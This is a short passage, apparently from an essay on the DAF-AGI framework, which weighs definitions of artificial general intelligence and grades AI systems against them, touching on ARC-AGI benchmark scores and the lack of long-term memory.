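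Supporters of the claim can reply that the stricter approaches are too demanding, and that a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do should not fail because it lacks a good memory. DAF-AGI treats this as a legitimate argument for preferring one definition, and says supporters should make it openly, but does not treat it as evidence about what the systems can do. One researcher chose and grouped the definitions and assigned the grades, so others might well assign different grades.

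New evidence can still change a row in the table. The 24 per cent score was on ARC-AGI-2, and newer models have since done so well on that test and on ARC-AGI-3 that the reason for the "no" largely no longer applies. A system that cannot remember last week's conversation still fails the standard in the row above.
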